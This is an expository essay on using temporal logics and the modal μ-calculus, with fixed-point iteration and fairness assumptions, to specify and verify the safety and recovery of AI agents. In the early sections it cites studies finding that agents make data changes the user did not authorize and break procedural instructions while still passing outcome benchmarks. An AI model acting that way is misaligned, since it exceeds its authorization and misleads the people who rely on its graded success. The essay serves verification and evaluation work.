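# Temporal and Fixed-Point Logics for Specifying Safety and Liveness of AI Agents

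## Agents as running systems, and the difference between safety and liveness

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. A temporal formula can state that a condition always holds, that an event eventually happens, or that one event comes before another. Fixed-point logics, mainly the modal μ-calculus, can express more than temporal logics. They build such statements by applying a one-step condition repeatedly until the result stops changing. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic into computer science as a way to reason about the correctness of programs, including several running at once. Researchers now apply the same languages to AI agents, which are systems that choose actions over many steps. In many recent agents, a large language model chooses the actions, which are mostly calls to software tools, such as looking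 up a booking, issuing a refund, or sending an email.

People want guarantees that such a system will never change customer data before a person has approved the change, and that it will return to normal service after a failure. Both guarantees are awkward to state as tests because they cover the whole of every possible run.

### What an output test leaves out

A traditional program specification relates input to output. It requires that if the program starts on a permitted input and halts, its answer is correct. Pnueli objected that this ignores operating systems and real-time programs, which normally do not halt. He proposed to define their correctness by how they respond to requests, so that whenever a request arrives, the system grants it. The same objection applies to an agent that looks after an inbox or a server, because it produces no final output to grade.

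Many agents do finish, but a case in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) suggests that even for them, inspecting the final state of the database isn't enough. A simulated airline customer with seven reservations suspects that some are duplicates, and the agent cancels the two that conflict. The run gets full marks on the benchmark because the database ends up correct. The paper's tool, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and uses language models to judge compliance, flagged four messages in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool at the same time, against its instructions. The agent also never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations, a step in the plan that the tool had derived from the task. A lookup doesn't change the database, so inspecting the final state can't reveal that one was skipped.

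Sharma and colleagues ran the tool on 424 recorded customer-service conversations, with agents built on three older models, and found rule violations that outcome scores had missed. The measured rate of such cases depends heavily on how they are counted. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct end state reached through violations a "corrupt success", and reports that these make up about 27% of successes for GPT-5 and above 75% for a Mistral model in retail and airline tasks. Its criteria include two measures of interaction quality, so not every case is a breach of procedure.

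*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does not use language-model judges. It lists in advance which changes the user has authorized in each of 201 office tasks, and a program compares every change an agent makes with that list. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also contained an unauthorized change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and had no goal it could fail to meet. The figure for the remaining 156 tasks, 4.1%, is more relevant here. Even in those tasks, a stricter inspection of the final state would catch some unauthorized changes, such as a stray comment left on a ticket. It would miss errors in the order of events, because a change made before approval can leave the same records as one made after it.

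Grading whole runs instead of end states fixes this only for the runs somebody has watched. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, pointed out that concurrent processes can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively. An agent that exchanges messages with customers and unreliable services has the same problem. A guarantee therefore needs a mathematical object that contains every possible run.

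### States, runs and traces

An agent can be modeled as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more of them initial, and the possible steps between them. The state must include everything that affects what can happen next, such as the conversation so far, the records the agent can alter and any tool calls that have not yet returned. The steps must include changes caused by the environment, such as a payment service timing out, as well as the agent's own actions. Without such environment steps, any claim about recovery from failure would be vacuous.

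Modellers leave out nearly all of the detail. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) represents each sub-task that a language-model agent hands out with a few named states, including READY, IN PROGRESS, COMPLETED, FAILED and RETRY SCHEDULED. This description omits the language model's reasoning entirely, but it records that a sub-task in progress may complete or fail, and that a failed one may be retried.

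Model A, a toy example, is smaller still. It has three states: N (normal), D (degraded) and R (repairing), with N as the initial state. These are all its steps:

| From | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| N | N, D |
| D | R |
| R | N, D |

A normal system can stay normal or degrade, a degraded system goes into repair, and a repair either succeeds or fails. The model has one atomic proposition (a basic yes-or-no fact about a state), "ok", which is true only in the normal state, N.

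A run is an infinite sequence of states that follows the model's steps. The runs of model A include N, N, N, …; N, D, R, N, D, R, …, where the system breaks down and recovers forever; and N, D, R, D, R, D, …, where every repair fails. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a finished run by repeating its last state forever, so an agent that finishes its task also has an infinite run. In a transition system, this means that every state has at least one successor, possibly itself.

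The trace of a run records which atomic propositions hold at each point. The run N, D, R, N has the trace ok, not ok, not ok, ok. D and R produce the same entry, so you cannot tell a broken system from one under repair by the trace alone. If the difference matters to the guarantee, the modeller has to add a proposition for it.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport divided program correctness into two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Almost fifty years later, Lamport (2024) described the distinction in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* as one between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. In the popular version, safety means that nothing bad ever happens and liveness means that something good eventually happens, but "bad" and "good"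 add a value judgement that the mathematics doesn't need.

Informal wording leaves borderline cases. "The agent answers within ten steps" sounds like a promise that something will happen, so is it liveness? Alpern and Schneider's definitions settle such questions. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property when all its runs belong to the set. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a sequence $\sigma$. Then P is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

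$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all infinite sequences of states. In words, every violation has a bad finite prefix, a beginning after which no continuation can put things right. P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence $\alpha$,

$$\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

so that no beginning is ever beyond rescue. The ten-step promise turns out to be safety, because ten steps without an answer settle the matter. Take away the deadline and it becomes liveness.

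The continuation $\beta$ need not be one that the system could follow. "Every failure is eventually repaired" is therefore a liveness property even when an agent has no repair routine and so doesn't satisfy it.

A safety violation happens at an identifiable point, but the "good thing" in a liveness property need not. Alpern and Schneider allow it to be an infinite collection of events, such as a process making progress infinitely often. They also argue that no looser definition of liveness would work. If some finite beginning of an execution could not be extended to satisfy the property, that beginning would already violate it, so the property would be partly a safety property.

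To prove a safety property, one usually finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of retries left. The distinction also matters when reading logs, because a finite log alone cannot refute a liveness property.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "no data change before approval, and approval comes" has a safety part, that no data change happens before approval, and a liveness part, that approval eventually comes. An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety part, even if approval never comes. But the agent can't ensure the liveness part, because a person has to give the approval and may never do so. One good reason to split a requirement this way is to notice such dependencies early.

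Alpern and Schneider proved that such a split always exists, since every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology (safety properties are the closed sets, liveness properties the dense ones), but the argument can also be given without it. Given any property P, let S be the set of sequences whose finite beginnings can all be extended to sequences in P. S contains P, and S is a safety property because any sequence outside S has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P, and no sequence with that beginning is in S. Let L be the set of sequences that are in P or outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in L. If the beginning can be extended to a sequence in P, that sequence is in L; otherwise, all its extensions are outside S and therefore in L. Any sequence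 in both S and L must be in P, because the only other sequences in L are outside S.

The safety–liveness split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. The theorem alone doesn't show this, since the same paper shows that, with at least two states available, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, which have no natural reading. Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider later showed how to compute the safety and liveness parts when the property is given as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences.

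### Writing the guarantees down

Linear temporal logic, LTL, describes single runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and", "or", "implies" (→) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Meaning at a point of a run | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later point | G(refund → approved): every refund has approval |
| F p | p holds now or at some later point | F report: the agent eventually delivers its report |
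| X p | p holds at the next point | G(delete → X logged): a log entry immediately follows every deletion |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every point before that | ¬change U approved: approval comes, and no data change precedes it |

A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. G F ok means that the system is ok infinitely often, while F G ok means that it stays ok from some point on. The run N, D, R, N, D, R, … of model A satisfies G F ok but violates F G ok.

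Some guarantees concern what remains possible, which no single run can show. Computation tree logic, CTL, handles these by putting A ("on all runs from here") or E ("on some run from here") before each temporal operator. Allegrini and colleagues write thirty requirements for language-model agents in temporal logic, and a few of them, with shortened names, show the common pairs:

- AG(request → AF response): on all runs, at every point, a user's request leads eventually to a response.
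- AG(error → AX error): a sub-task in the terminal ERROR state stays there at every possible next step.
- EF response: on some run, the agent replies to the user.

They also require that a sub-task enters COMPLETED only from IN PROGRESS. None of these operators refers to earlier states, so their formula uses a variable called "previous_state", which the model has to include in its state. Lamport had already claimed in 1977 that any safety property can be expressed as an invariant if such variables are added.

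In model A, AG EF ok ("recovery always remains possible") holds because from each of the three states some run leads back to N. AG AF ok ("recovery always comes") fails because on the run N, D, R, D, R, … the system never recovers. The two requirements are easy to confuse when written in English.

### Three questions to ask of any guarantee

A claim that an agent provably recovers from failure depends on whether the formula expresses what its author meant, whether the model matches the agent, and whether the check succeeds. A positive answer to one of these questions is no evidence about the others.

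Even careful work can use the wrong formula. Allegrini and colleagues describe EF response as meaning that it is "always possible" to reach a reply, but that description calls for AG EF response. Evaluated at the initial state, EF response requires only that one run from the start contains a reply. An agent that could get irrecoverably stuck after its first step would still satisfy it, as long as some other run contained a reply.

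The analysis assumes that the validation module, which vets outside tools before use, is correct, and it leaves deriving models from real code to future work. It also assumes that every call to an outside agent or tool eventually gets an answer. If a real payment service can hang forever, a proof that every user gets a response does not carry over to the deployed system. Atomic propositions need the same scrutiny, because someone has to connect "approved" to a test on real data. Checking that the manager clicked is very different from checking that the language model reported the manager's agreement.

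A computer can run the check, but a person has to interpret a failure. For example, G F ok fails on model A, with the counterexample N, D, R, D, R, …. The agent's design may be flawed. But if the actual repair procedure never fails more than twice in a row, the agent cannot produce this run, and the model needs correcting. And if the requirement was only that recovery remain possible, the right formula was AG EF ok, which model A satisfies.

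## How least and greatest fixed points express recovery and continued safety

Model A is small enough for you to see from its table of steps that recovery always remains possible but doesn't always happen. Checking larger systems requires an algorithm, and the modal μ-calculus is close to a notation for one. Its basic formulas describe the present state and the next step, and the operators μ and ν apply such a description repeatedly until the result stops changing.

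### Formulas as equations between sets of states

Dexter Kozen introduced the modal μ-calculus in 1983. With p for an atomic proposition and X for a variable that stands for a set of states, the grammar of its formulas is

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg p \mid X \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \varphi\vee\varphi \mid \Box\varphi \mid \Diamond\varphi \mid \mu X.\varphi \mid \nu X.\varphi$$

Each formula denotes the set of states in which it holds. In model A, "ok" denotes {N}. The symbol ∧ ("and") means the intersection of two sets, and ∨ ("or") means their union. The formula □φ holds in a state if every next state satisfies φ, and ◇φ holds if at least one does. In model A, ◇ok holds in N and R, which both have a step to N, while □ok holds nowhere, because every state has a step to a state other than N.

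Without μ and ν, the logic has a short range. Lenzi (2005), in *The Modal µ-Calculus*, points out that such a formula, if its length is n, can only describe states at most n steps away. "Always" and "eventually" have no such limit, so they need a definition that refers to itself. A system is safe forever if it is safe now and, whichever step comes next, it is safe forever from there. As an equation between sets of states, this becomes

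$$X = \mathit{safe} \wedge \Box X$$

The equation can have more than one solution. If all three states of model A are safe, {N, D, R} solves it, but so does the empty set, because no state has all its next states in the empty set. The formula νX.(safe ∧ □X) denotes the largest solution, which matches the English description. Replacing ν with μ would give the smallest solution, which is empty in any system where every state has a next state, however safe the system is.

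Some equations, such as X = ¬X, have no solution, because no set equals its own complement. The grammar avoids this by allowing ¬ only directly before a proposition. Let f(U) be the set of states that satisfy the body of a fixed-point formula when X stands for U. Since no variable has a negation before it, f is monotone, meaning that if U ⊆ V, then f(U) ⊆ f(V). The restriction doesn't reduce what the logic can express, because we can negate any formula in which μ or ν binds every variable by swapping ∧ with ∨, □ with ◇, μ with ν, and each proposition with its negation.

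If f is monotone, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that U = f(U) has a smallest and a largest solution. To find the largest, call a set U self-supporting if U ⊆ f(U), and let G be the union of all self-supporting sets. Each such U lies inside G, so monotonicity gives U ⊆ f(U) ⊆ f(G), and hence G ⊆ f(G). Applying f to both sides gives f(G) ⊆ f(f(G)), so f(G) is also self-supporting and lies inside G. Therefore G = f(G). Every solution is self-supporting, so it lies inside G, which makes G the largest. By a symmetric argument, the smallest solution is the intersection of all sets U with f(U) ⊆ U.

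For "always safe", a set of states supports itself if all its states are safe and no step leaves it. People look for this kind of invariant when they prove a safety property by hand, and the ν-formula denotes the largest one.

In a finite system, you can compute both solutions by iteration. *Certification for μ calculus with winning strategies* (Hofmann and Rueß, 2013) describes the usual procedure, which starts from the empty set for μ or the set of all states for ν and applies f until the set stops changing. Because f is monotone, the sets only grow for μ and only shrink for ν, so a system with n states needs at most n rounds before the result is stable.

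### The recovery formulas on model A

Let "safe" be false in any state where the agent changes customer data without approval, and suppose model A's repair routine does this, so R is the only unsafe state. The iteration for νX.(safe ∧ □X) starts from {N, D, R}. It removes R in round one because R is unsafe, D in round two because D leads to R, and N in round three because N has a step to D. No state guarantees continued safety, and the states are removed in the reverse order of the path to the violation. If the repair routine asks for approval first, all three states are safe and the first round removes nothing.

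The formula for recovery on every run is μY.(ok ∨ □Y), which is AF ok in CTL. A state enters the set if it is ok or if all its successors are already in the set. N enters in the first round. D's only successor is R, and R's successors are N and D, so D and R can each enter only after the other. Neither ever enters, and the iteration stops at {N}.

If you wrote ν by mistake, the iteration would start from all three states and never remove any. The formula νY.(ok ∨ □Y) holds everywhere because it also accepts runs that never recover. Lenzi explains the difference with the slogan that μ stands for finite looping and ν for endless looping. He adds that it is "not unreasonable" to equate μ with liveness and ν with safety, which is a good guide for simple formulas like these.

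Replacing □ with ◇ gives μY.(ok ∨ ◇Y), which holds in every state from which at least one run recovers. The iteration produces {N}, then {N, R}, then {N, R, D}.

Both μ-formulas describe recovery from the present state only. A guarantee for the agent's whole lifetime has to hold at every reachable state, which means putting the μ-formula where "safe" stood:

- Recovery is always possible: νX.((μY.(ok ∨ ◇Y)) ∧ □X), or AG EF ok.
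- Recovery is always inevitable: νX.((μY.(ok ∨ □Y)) ∧ □X), or AG AF ok.

The inner part of the formula for possible recovery denotes all three states, so the outer iteration removes none and model A satisfies the formula. The inner part of the formula for inevitable recovery denotes {N}, so the first outer round leaves only N. The second round removes N as well, because N has a step to D. No state of model A satisfies this formula, because there is a run on which D and R alternate forever.

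### A model with a hand-over

When a repair fails in Model B, the system enters a new state H instead of returning to D. In H, a person takes over and restores normal service.

| From | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| N | N, D |
| D | R |
| R | N, H |
| H | N |

Again "ok" is true only in N. This time the iteration for μY.(ok ∨ □Y) doesn't get stuck:

| Round | Set | Why the new state enters |
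|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | N is ok |
| 2 | N, H | H leads only to N |
| 3 | N, H, R | R leads only to N and H |
| 4 | N, H, R, D | D leads only to R |

All four states are in the set, so the outer ν removes none of them, and recovery is always inevitable in model B. The round numbers also limit how long recovery can take. A state that enters in round k reaches N within k − 1 steps on every run, so D recovers within three steps, and its longest route is D, R, H, N. The round number falls with each step until the run reaches N, so it serves as the decreasing quantity that a proof of liveness needs, and the algorithm computes it as a by-product.

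Adding "safe" gives the full guarantee, that the system is safe at every point and recovers from every failure:

$$\nu X.\big(\mathit{safe} \wedge (\mu Y.(\mathit{ok}\vee\Box Y)) \wedge \Box X\big)$$

If all four states are safe, model B satisfies the combined formula. If the repair routine still changes customer data without approval, the outer iteration goes from {N, D, H} to {N, H} to {H} to the empty set, so the formula fails in every state. Recovery remains inevitable, but the agent recovers by unsafe means. The formula is equivalent to the conjunction of "always safe" and "recovery always inevitable", so a designer can check the two separately and learn which one failed.

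### Nesting and alternation

The recovery formulas put a μ inside a ν, but the inner formula never mentions X. You can compute it once, treat the result as if it were an atomic proposition, and then run the outer iteration. Some requirements don't come apart like this. With "fault" true in D, the following formula means that some run has infinitely many faults:

$$\nu X.\mu Y.\big((\mathit{fault}\wedge\Diamond X)\vee\Diamond Y\big)$$

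The Y part requires a path that reaches a fault after finitely many steps. The X part requires that the same be possible again one step after the fault. Because the inner formula contains X, each change in X requires recomputing the inner set.

In a variant of this example, N still leads to N or D, but D leads straight to H and H leads only to itself, so a person takes over for good after the first failure. Starting with X = {N, D, H}, the inner iteration finds D, where there is a fault, and then N, which leads to D. X therefore becomes {N, D}. The inner iteration then restarts and finds nothing, because D leads only to H, which is no longer in X. X therefore becomes empty, which is correct because no run of this variant has a second fault.

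By contrast, the fixed points in νX.((μY.(fault ∨ ◇Y)) ∧ ◇X) are not mutually dependent. This formula means that on some run a fault always remains possible. In the variant, it holds in N because on the run N, N, N, … a fault is always possible but never happens. Lenzi uses the same pair of formulas, under the names "always eventually" and "infinitely often", to explain which dependence between fixed points should count as alternation.

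Alternation also appears when you ask for a recovery that lasts. Negating "some run has infinitely many faults" and putting ok in place of ¬fault gives

$$\mu X.\nu Y.\big((\mathit{ok}\vee\Box X)\wedge\Box Y\big)$$

which means that every run eventually stays ok, or F G ok in LTL. Model B fails this one, since its runs can break down and recover forever.

### Counting alternations, and why no number is enough

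Alternation depth measures how many times μ and ν alternate in a chain of mutually dependent fixed points. *Size matters in the modal μ-calculus* (2020) calls it the most important measure of a formula's complexity after size. *The Descriptive Complexity of Modal μ Model-checking Games* (2017) says the aim is to count only the alternations that make checking harder.

The usual definition, due to Damian Niwiński, builds classes of formulas in layers. Σ₀ and Π₀ both consist of the formulas with no fixed points. Σₙ₊₁ is the smallest class that contains Σₙ and Πₙ and is closed under ∧, ∨, □, ◇, μ and substitution. Substitution replaces a variable of one formula in the class with another formula in the class, provided no μ or ν in the surrounding formula captures a variable of the inserted one. Πₙ₊₁ is defined the same way, with ν in place of μ. A formula's depth is the smallest n for which it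 belongs to both Σₙ₊₁ and Πₙ₊₁.

The substitution rule keeps the alternation depth of the recovery formulas low. "Recovery always inevitable" comes from substituting a Σ₁ formula into a Π₁ formula, so it is in both Σ₂ and Π₂ and has depth 1. "Some run has infinitely many faults" has depth 2. Lenzi gives a trickier case, μX.νY.(□Y ∧ μZ.□(X ∨ Z)), which appears to have three alternating layers. The innermost part refers to X but not to Y, so the formula has depth 2 under Niwiński's definition. An older definition by Emerson and Lei, which ignores only inner formulas with no free variables, gives 3. *The μ-Calculus Alternation Hierarchy Collapses over Structures with Restricted Connectivity* (2012) warns that authors still differ on the definition. It also notes that depth depends on how a formula is written, so a formula of high depth may have a simpler equivalent.

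Such simplification has limits. Julian Bradfield proved in 1996 that for every n, some formula in Σₙ is not equivalent to any formula in Πₙ, so each extra alternation lets the logic express something new. André Arnold later found another proof, which Lenzi sketches. Let Wₙ be a Σₙ formula that holds where the first player wins a parity game, a two-player game on a graph that corresponds to checking a μ-calculus formula. For any Σₙ formula, Arnold translates each tree into another tree that satisfies Wₙ exactly when the original tree satisfies the formula. If Wₙ were equivalent to a Πₙ formula, ¬Wₙ would be equivalent to a Σₙ formula, so there would be a translation g for which a tree t satisfies ¬Wₙ exactly when g(t) satisfies Wₙ. Arnold's translations shrink the distance between trees, so some tree t equals g(t) and would satisfy Wₙ exactly when it doesn't, which is impossible.

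The theorem concerns all transition systems together. On a single finite system, you can always unroll the iteration. In model B, for example, ok ∨ □(ok ∨ □(ok ∨ □ok)) denotes the same set as μY.(ok ∨ □Y). But a requirement should stay correct when the design changes, and the unrolled formula becomes wrong if a new state makes recovery take one step longer.

The hierarchy can also collapse on restricted classes of systems. Pacheco (2025), in *The μ-calculus' Alternation Hierarchy is Strict over Non-Trivial Fusion Logics*, cites a proof that every formula is equivalent to one with no fixed points when the relation between states is an equivalence relation. Logicians use such relations to model what an agent knows, by linking the states the agent can't tell apart. Pacheco proved that the hierarchy is strict when there are two such relations, one for each of two agents.

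How much alternation do people need in practice? Lenzi reports a common opinion that two alternating fixed points are always enough and that even two are unusual. The main exception he gives is fairness, and his own formula for it has three:

$$\nu X.\mu Y.\nu Z.\big([a]X \wedge (\langle a\rangle \mathit{true} \rightarrow [-a]Y) \wedge [-a]Z\big)$$

Here the steps carry action labels. ⟨a⟩φ means that some step labelled a leads to a state satisfying φ, [a]φ means that all such steps do, and −a stands for every action except a. The formula means that if action a is possible infinitely often on a run, it is performed infinitely often on that run. This is a requirement on the system, and model A fails it because it has a run on which repairs could succeed but never do. The verdict on model A requires a conditional formula, meaning that recovery is inevitable if the system treats successful repairs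 fairly. Lenzi left a formula of this kind as an exercise for the reader.

### Repairing the verdict on model A

Fairness assumptions are hard to express in the modal μ-calculus. Spronck (2023), in *Fairness Assumptions in the Modal µ-Calculus*, quotes Bradfield and Colin Stirling on experts who spent an hour or two deciding whether a one-line fixed-point formula meant what its writer intended. In LTL you can write the fairness assumption, an arrow and then the requirement, because the assumption and the requirement both concern the same run. A μ-calculus formula holds or fails in a state, so you can't write "this run is fair" as a separate formula before the arrow and have to build the assumption into the fixed points.

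*Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal µ-Calculus Formulae* (Spronck, Luttik and Willemse, 2024) develops templates for this and proves them correct by hand for finite systems, leaving formalization in a proof assistant to future work. Each template combines a liveness requirement with an assumption about which runs are realistic. To apply them to model A, we label its steps serve (N to N), fail (N to D), start (D to R), restore (R to N) and abandon (R to D). We can then ask which assumptions exclude the run N, D, R, D, R, …, in which the agent abandons every repair.

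| Assumption | Condition for a run to count as realistic | Does it exclude the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | It doesn't stop while some action is possible | No, the run never stops |
| Justness | If an action is possible, then that action or one that interferes with it eventually occurs | No, abandon interferes with restore |
| Weak fairness | An action that is possible in every state from some point on eventually occurs | No, restore is impossible in D |
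| Strong fairness | An action that is possible infinitely often occurs infinitely often | Yes |
| Hyperfairness | An action that can always become possible again occurs infinitely often | Yes |

In justness, the modeller decides which actions interfere with which, but if b can make a impossible, b must count as interfering with a. In model A, abandon leads from R, where restore is possible, to D, where it isn't. Abandon must therefore count as interfering with restore, so justness can't exclude the run, whatever else the modeller decides.

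Strong fairness reverses the verdict because it excludes runs on which restore is possible infinitely often but occurs only finitely often. Any run of model A that stops returning to N is such a run, since it must end up alternating between D and R. All strongly fair runs therefore recover from every failure.

The result depends on how the actions are labelled. Suppose R has only one action, "attempt", which sometimes leads to N and sometimes to D. This is arguably the better model of an agent that calls a repair tool, since the agent chooses the call and the environment determines the outcome. The bad run is now strongly fair, because "attempt" occurs infinitely often. Only hyperfairness excludes it, because "serve" can always become possible again but never occurs.

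Fairness assumptions don't affect whether a system satisfies a safety property, provided that every finite path can be extended to a fair run. Any run that violates a safety property has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. Extending that prefix to a fair run therefore gives a fair run that also violates the property. On finite systems, all the assumptions in the table meet this condition, so "always safe" needs no template.

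### How the templates work

The templates describe a violating path and then deny that one exists. For the requirement that restore follows every failure, a violating path has some beginning that ends in "fail", after which "restore" never occurs. Under progress alone, and since every state of model A has a step, the template reduces to

$$\neg\langle \mathit{Act}^*\cdot \mathit{fail}\rangle\,\nu X.\langle -\mathit{restore}\rangle X$$

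where Act* means any finite sequence of actions. The ν-formula holds wherever the system can go on forever without a restore. In model A that includes D, so the whole formula is false, in agreement with the earlier calculation.

Weak fairness needs an indirect encoding because "possible in every state from now on" concerns an infinite future. Spronck and colleagues instead require that whenever an action is possible, it either occurs or becomes impossible within finitely many steps. A path is weakly fair if this holds at every state. The template expresses this finite-step condition with a μ, inside a ν that requires the condition to hold forever. The μ formula refers back to the ν variable, so the fixed points truly alternate. The templates for justness and for the weaker of two versions of hyperfairness have the same structure. This approach fails for strong fairness because seeing an action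 become impossible several times doesn't show whether it will be possible infinitely often.

The strong-fairness template instead covers every way of dividing the actions into a non-empty set F, whose members occur infinitely often on the supposed violating path, and the rest, which eventually become permanently impossible. In model A, after a failure and without a restore, the system can only move between D and R. If F leaves out restore, restore must eventually become permanently impossible, but it is possible in R. If F includes restore, it must occur, but it can't occur on a violating path. Model A therefore has no fair violating path, so the guarantee holds.

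The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of actions. Five actions give 31 non-empty sets, and an agent with thirty tools, each counted as one action, would give more than a billion. Spronck and colleagues say that the formula isn't practical beyond small models. They suggest applying fairness to groups of actions to reduce the number of cases, and they don't know whether a more efficient formula exists.

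The weak-fairness template made it possible to verify a property of Dekker's algorithm that earlier researchers had given up on. The algorithm keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time, and the property is that every process that asks for the resource eventually gets it. In the earlier study, the model checker mCRL2 reported a violating run that the researchers considered unfair. They changed the formula to exclude that run, got another unfair run, and moved on to an easier algorithm. With the weak-fairness template, mCRL2 also reported a violation at first, because both processes used the same label for the same operation and one process's action could count as the other's. The check succeeded after Spronck and colleagues added the process to each label and allowed processes to never ask for the resource. An agent model that uses one label "retry" for several tools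 risks the same problem.

### Justifying a fairness assumption for an agent

Because modellers leave out detail, a model often contains endless runs that the real system lacks. Spronck's example is a button that works a thousand times and then stops, which a modeller may represent as one that works forever. Fairness assumptions remove such runs, but an assumption that removes too many runs will hide real violations.

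Model A uses a single state R for every repair attempt, whatever the failure, so "restore" can be possible in R even if it would succeed in only some of the real situations R represents. If failures come from an intermittent network, each attempt has a new chance of success, and an endless run of failures is unrealistic. With a fixed positive chance of success on every attempt, recovery has probability one. But if the agent has the wrong password, every attempt will fail, and users will see the run N, D, R, D, R, …. Assuming strong fairness would then prove recovery by excluding the run that the check should have found. A language-model agent that reads the same error message may also choose the same useless repair each time. Assuming strong fairness therefore requires evidence that repeated attempts really differ, and a better model would separate temporary failures from permanent ones.

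Spronck and colleagues let the modeller declare some actions "blocking", which means that they need the environment's cooperation and no assumption can require them to occur. A manager's approval or a customer's reply should normally be blocking. Allegrini and colleagues assume that every outside call eventually gets an answer, which amounts to declaring those answers non-blocking. Failures should be blocking too, because if "fail" is non-blocking in model A, strong fairness discards the run on which the system works normally forever, and one could then "prove" that the agent breaks down infinitely often.

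Even a justified fairness assumption gives no deadline, and a finite log cannot refute it, just as it cannot refute a liveness property. If the designer controls the agent's retry logic, it is usually better to limit the number of attempts and then hand over, as in model B. The limit is a safety property, so a finite log can show a violation.

Model B has its own optimistic assumption, though, which is that a person always restores service in one step. Add a step from H to itself, in which the agent waits. The iteration for μY.(ok ∨ □Y) then stops at {N}, because the person may never act. Weak fairness would rule out the endless wait, since the person could act at every point of it, but the action belongs to the person and ought to be blocking. What the agent can guarantee without relying on the person is that it either recovers or hands over. With a proposition "handed over" that is true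 in H, the formula is

$$\nu X.\big((\mu Y.(\mathit{ok}\vee \mathit{handed\ over}\vee\Box Y))\wedge\Box X\big)$$

N and H enter the inner set in round one, R in round two and D in round three. From D, the agent needs at most two steps to restore service or reach a person, and this holds without any fairness assumption.

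## Theorems on what each logic can and cannot express

Model B's last guarantee, that the agent always either recovers or hands over, doesn't need fixed points. It is G F(ok ∨ handed over) in LTL and AG AF(ok ∨ handed over) in CTL, and in every transition system both hold in exactly the same states as the μ-calculus formula. Other requirements can be expressed in one logic but not in another.

CTL*, a fourth logic, lets you put A or E before a whole LTL formula, not just before a single temporal operator, and nest the results. For example, A(F G ok) is a formula of CTL* but not of CTL.

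| Requirement | LTL | CTL | CTL* | μ-calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund has approval | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| On every run, the system is ok infinitely often | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recovery always remains possible | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Every run eventually stays ok | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Some run has infinitely many faults | no | no | yes | yes |
| On every run, ok holds at every second point | no | no | no | yes |

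Each "no" is a claim about all the formulas of a logic, so trying a few candidates cannot establish it.

### What LTL misses: recovery that remains possible

Bradfield and Walukiewicz, in *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, follow the usual convention that a state satisfies an LTL formula when every run from that state does. If a system satisfies an LTL formula, it still does after you delete some of its steps, as long as every state keeps at least one successor. This is because every run of the smaller system was already a run of the original.

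AG EF ok can become false after such a deletion. Model A satisfies it because a repair can always succeed. If you delete the step from R to N, D and R lead only to each other, so recovery is impossible after the first failure. No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF ok, because such a formula would hold in model A and therefore also in the reduced model, where AG EF ok is false.

This matters when someone restricts an agent that has already passed its checks. Withdrawing a permission from the repair tool preserves every LTL guarantee but can still turn a recoverable failure into a trap. The preservation of LTL guarantees depends on the condition about successors. In model B, the only step from H leads to N, so deleting it requires adding another. If the new step goes from H to itself, it creates a new run on which the system never recovers. Real agents often gain an error state when they lose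 a tool, and then the argument no longer ensures that LTL guarantees are preserved.

"Some run has infinitely many faults" is not expressible in LTL either, since deleting the steps that lead to faults makes it false. An easy workaround is to check F G ¬fault and reverse the answer. This doesn't work for AG EF ok, because its negation, "some run reaches a state from which recovery is impossible", also becomes false when the steps into such states are deleted.

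### What CTL misses: runs that settle down

A system has three states, a, b and c. State a is ok and can step to itself or to b. State b is not ok and leads only to c. State c is ok and leads only to itself. For example, a could be an agent working with a temporary password, b the outage when that password expires, and c the agent working with a permanent one.

Every run from a either stays in a forever or passes through b once and then stays in c, so F G ok holds on all of them. The obvious CTL candidate, AF AG ok, fails at a. AG ok holds only in c, because an outage is still possible from a, and the run a, a, a, … never reaches c. AF AG ok requires every run to reach a state from which no outage is possible, while F G ok requires only that each run has no outages from some point on.

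Bradfield and Walukiewicz use the alternation hierarchy to show that no CTL formula can express F G ok, which the failure of one candidate does not prove. Every CTL formula translates into a μ-calculus formula without alternation, and because the hierarchy is strict, no such formula can express that some path has infinitely many events of a given kind. CTL can negate any of its formulas, so it also cannot express that every path has only finitely many such events. If the events are faults, meaning states where ok is false, this property is F G ok.

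The μ-calculus formula for F G ok is the one with true alternation, μX.νY.((ok ∨ □X) ∧ □Y). On the three-state system it takes two outer rounds:

| Outer round | X at the start | Inner iteration for Y | X at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | removes b, which is not ok, then a, which has a step to b | {c} |
| 2 | {c} | removes nothing: a and c are ok, and b leads only to c | {a, b, c} |

A state is in the set after round k exactly when no run from it has more than k − 1 points that are not ok. After round one, this means that no run has an outage, and after round two, that no run has more than one. The formula sets no limit on how long the system may stay in a before the outage, whereas AF AG ok would need such a limit. Bradfield and Walukiewicz call this kind of formula a "slightly cryptic" way to express its property.

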